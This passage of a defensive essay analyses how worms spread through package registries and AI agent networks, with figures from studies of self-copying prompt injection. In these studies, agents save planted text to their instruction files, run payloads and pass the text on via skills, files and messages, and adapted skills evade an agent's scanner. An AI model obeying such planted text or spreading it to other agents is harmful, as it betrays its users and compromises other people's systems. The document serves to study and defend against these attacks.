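With an R0 of 5 and a scanner that checks every installation and catches 87 percent of worms, the formula gives an R of 0.65. If every host uses the same scanner, R is 0 for 87 worms out of 100 and 5 for the other 13. The average is 0.65, but those 13 worms spread as if nobody had checked anything. If hosts use scanners that miss different worms, most of the hosts a worm reaches will catch it. R is then close to 0.65 for all 100 worms, and they all die out.

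Using different scanners is better than sharing one when they detect enough to push R below 1. But if R0 is 20, different scanners reduce every worm's R only to about 2.6, so all 100 keep spreading, whereas one shared scanner would stop 87 of them completely.

An attacker who prepares for a popular scanner can get past it on every host that relies on the same rules. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested malicious skills on Hermes Agent, an agent program whose built-in scanner has more than 65 rules. The scanner blocked the original skills every time but reported nothing for any of the researchers' three adapted versions, because its rules recognise patterns in commands and not what the commands achieve.

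On the other hand, correcting a shared check protects everyone at once. For example, npm's upload block in September 2025 applied to every publisher as soon as GitHub turned it on.

### Minutes to publish and minutes to withdraw

A scanner's detection rate doesn't measure how quickly its warning reaches people who are about to install something. We can compare the speed of the August worm with the speed of the response using the accounts by Likhith and Datadog Security Labs.

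| Time (UTC) | Minutes from the first malicious release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:08 | −27 | A comment from the maintainer's own account warns against publishing |
| 09:35 | 0 | The poisoned keyv release appears |
| 09:38 | 3 | The first package poisoned by the worm itself appears |
| 10:18 | 43 | Somebody raises the first public alarm |
| 10:39 | 64 | npm starts to remove releases |
| About 11:15 | 100 | npm's latest keyv version is a clean one again |
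| 13:20 | 225 | The count of packages poisoned by the worm reaches 433 |

StepSecurity says its monitoring flagged the releases within minutes of publication. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, but if it is right, most of the delay came after detection. The worm took three minutes to publish its first package, and the registry took more than an hour to start removing releases. Two infected releases were still the latest versions of their packages at 18:10.

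Suppose a poisoned release causes further infections at a steady rate, and would cause 20 if it stayed available for five hours. If the registry removed it after 100 minutes, it would cause about 6.7. To limit it to one, the registry would have to remove it within 15 minutes. Few registries can count on acting that fast, because a person may need to confirm the alarm first.

A waiting period gives the registry more time to remove a malicious release before hosts install it. If the installations that cause 90 percent of onward infections waited a day, a release that lasted 100 minutes would lead to 0.7 infections instead of 6.7, with no improvement in the scanner or the registry. The hosts could also check for other people's warnings during the wait. Without it, a build server that installs a release after two minutes would miss a warning that StepSecurity issues after five.

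Older worms spread too fast for these checks. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the Slammer worm infected most vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. Slammer attacked machines directly, while a package worm spreads only when somebody installs an infected release, and the registry can withdraw that release for everyone.

### Experiments with worms made of text

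Text worms, which spread when agents obey a passage and copy it, have no registry that can withdraw them.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* summarises two early experiments. In Morris II, an email contained text that caused an assistant to leak data and forward the text to the next assistant. The assistant retrieved the text when it searched old emails for useful information. In Agent Smith, the researchers put an image into the memory of one agent in a simulated population of up to a million. The agents chatted in pairs, and the image's effect spread to almost all of them.

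*Prompt Infection* (2024) found that in groups of cooperating agents, self-copying instructions did more harm than other malicious instructions in most scenarios. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the infection spread faster when all the agents could read a shared message history. In groups without a central agent, the infection followed a logistic curve, rising quickly and then leveling off as fewer uninfected agents remained.

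Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a real agent program, on an isolated system. In each of 2,250 trials, an infected agent tried to infect another through a web page, a skill or a direct message. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the text in its own instruction file, ran a test payload after a restart and passed the text on. Overall, 63 percent of trials succeeded, ranging from 40 percent with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent with Minimax-M2.5. Skills were the most reliable route, at 82 percent. In tests of chains of up to five agents, those that used direct messages averaged only three, because the agents reworded the text and gradually made it less effective.

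*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested assistants that never contact one another. Each simulated person had a private assistant, and people exchanged ordinary files such as reports and notes. The researchers poisoned one file and counted the assistants that later kept the file's instruction in memory. They did this in 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, then in three groups of 30 with three poisoned files per group.

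| Model behind every assistant | Assistants reached, small groups | Runs in which a chain reached a fourth assistant | Assistants reached, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

In the larger groups, each assistant infected early on passed the worm to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. If those values hold elsewhere, checks that prevented just over half of the infections would stop the worm. They may not hold, because the groups were small and synthetic and had no strong hubs.

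The spread was still uneven, with just over half of the infected assistants infecting nobody and the most infectious fifth causing 69 percent of the infections. One file kept infecting assistants for 41 of the 60 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, since the assistant could read the file again.

The researchers did not test the strongest models available. They needed 4,002 test runs to find a text that spread among assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 109 for the easiest model, and they stopped searching on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. They interpret this as evidence that attacks on stronger models are more expensive but still possible. That is plausible for Luna, but the Grok search ended too early to show whether an attack on it would be expensive or impossible.

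### Why scanners have little to examine

Signatures and hashes are of little use against text that agents reword as they pass it on, and a text worm may contain no code for a scanner to examine. In the tests on Hermes Agent, the instruction to spread was in plain language, and the scanner missed it in every trial.

A check can look at where an instruction came from instead of how it is worded. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a classifier that examines each new memory and flags it if it contains an instruction that seems to come from someone other than the user. The classifier flagged every memory infected by the main version of the attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. That attack was not designed to evade the classifier, so the detection rate could be much lower against an attacker who prepared for it.

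Worms that run code can also be harder to recognise when they use language models. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one that runs a language model on the machines it takes over and works out a separate attack for each new target. On an isolated network of 33 machines with planted weaknesses, it copied itself to an average of 62 percent of the machines within seven days. Blocking one of its attacks would not stop the others. Checks on packages and skills would not stop the worm either, because it breaks into running machines without needing to be installed. Guan and colleagues recommend isolating parts of a network from one another and fixing weaknesses before a worm can find them.

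### Limits on writing and sending

A text worm needs an agent that can save the text and pass it on. Zhang and colleagues tested whether two of OpenClaw's own controls could block these steps, using four of the five models.

| Step | No extra control | Shell commands restricted | Tools confined to a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves the text in its instruction file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| The payload runs | 71% | 0% | 0% |
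| The agent passes the text on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the payload but hardly affected the worm's spread, because an agent can edit a file or send a message without a shell command. Infected agents passed on the worm without showing signs of infection. The sandbox worked because OpenClaw discarded the agent's file changes at the end of each session, including the change to its instruction file. The sandbox also discards useful changes, so a person or the host has to decide what to keep. None of the 82 OpenClaw configurations that the researchers could read on GitHub had the sandbox turned on.

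Limits on outgoing traffic help when a worm depends on an outside server. The main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* used such a server to restore the text to its original wording before each hand-off. Allowing uploads only to listed addresses, or asking the user before any upload to a new address, would block this. A version without the server still infected 21 percent of assistants. The researchers tested that version on a different model, so the comparison with the main attack is rough, but the result shows that blocking the server does not always stop the spread.

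Limiting how many recipients an agent can message could also slow a worm. Zhang and colleagues estimate new infections per round by multiplying the number of contacts by the success rate, so at a 63 percent success rate, five contacts give about three new infections and one contact gives 0.63. Even a figure below one doesn't guarantee that the worm dies out, because an infected agent can try again in the next round. In their model, a worm limited to one contact dies out if people clean half of the infected agents in each round, but persists if they clean only 5 percent. A limit on recipients therefore has to be combined with finding and resetting infected agents quickly.

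The limits should be strictest for agents that read text from strangers. *Mind Viruses* (2026) points out that outsiders can reach only a few agents in a large team directly, so an attacker who wants to influence the rest needs text that spreads from agent to agent. An agent that answers public questions, for example, should not be able to write to files that other agents treat as instructions.

Separate containers may not be enough to keep agents apart. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that two containers started with one coding agent's default settings could exchange data over a shared network, although they were meant for unrelated tasks. Turning off the receiving container's network stopped the exchange. In a separate test, agents carried out harmful actions in at most 5 percent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 percent of cases when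 they took over another agent's unfinished harmful work. The researchers supplied that work themselves and say they have not shown an outbreak that spreads on its own.

At the clinic, the two developers' agents exchange text mainly through the shared repository. The build server already holds any change to `AGENTS.md` until the second developer approves it, so a worm could not quietly copy itself there. The agents also read the project's ordinary documentation, which has no such protection. When the developers review an agent's work, they should check the documentation for new instructions to copy, remember or send something.
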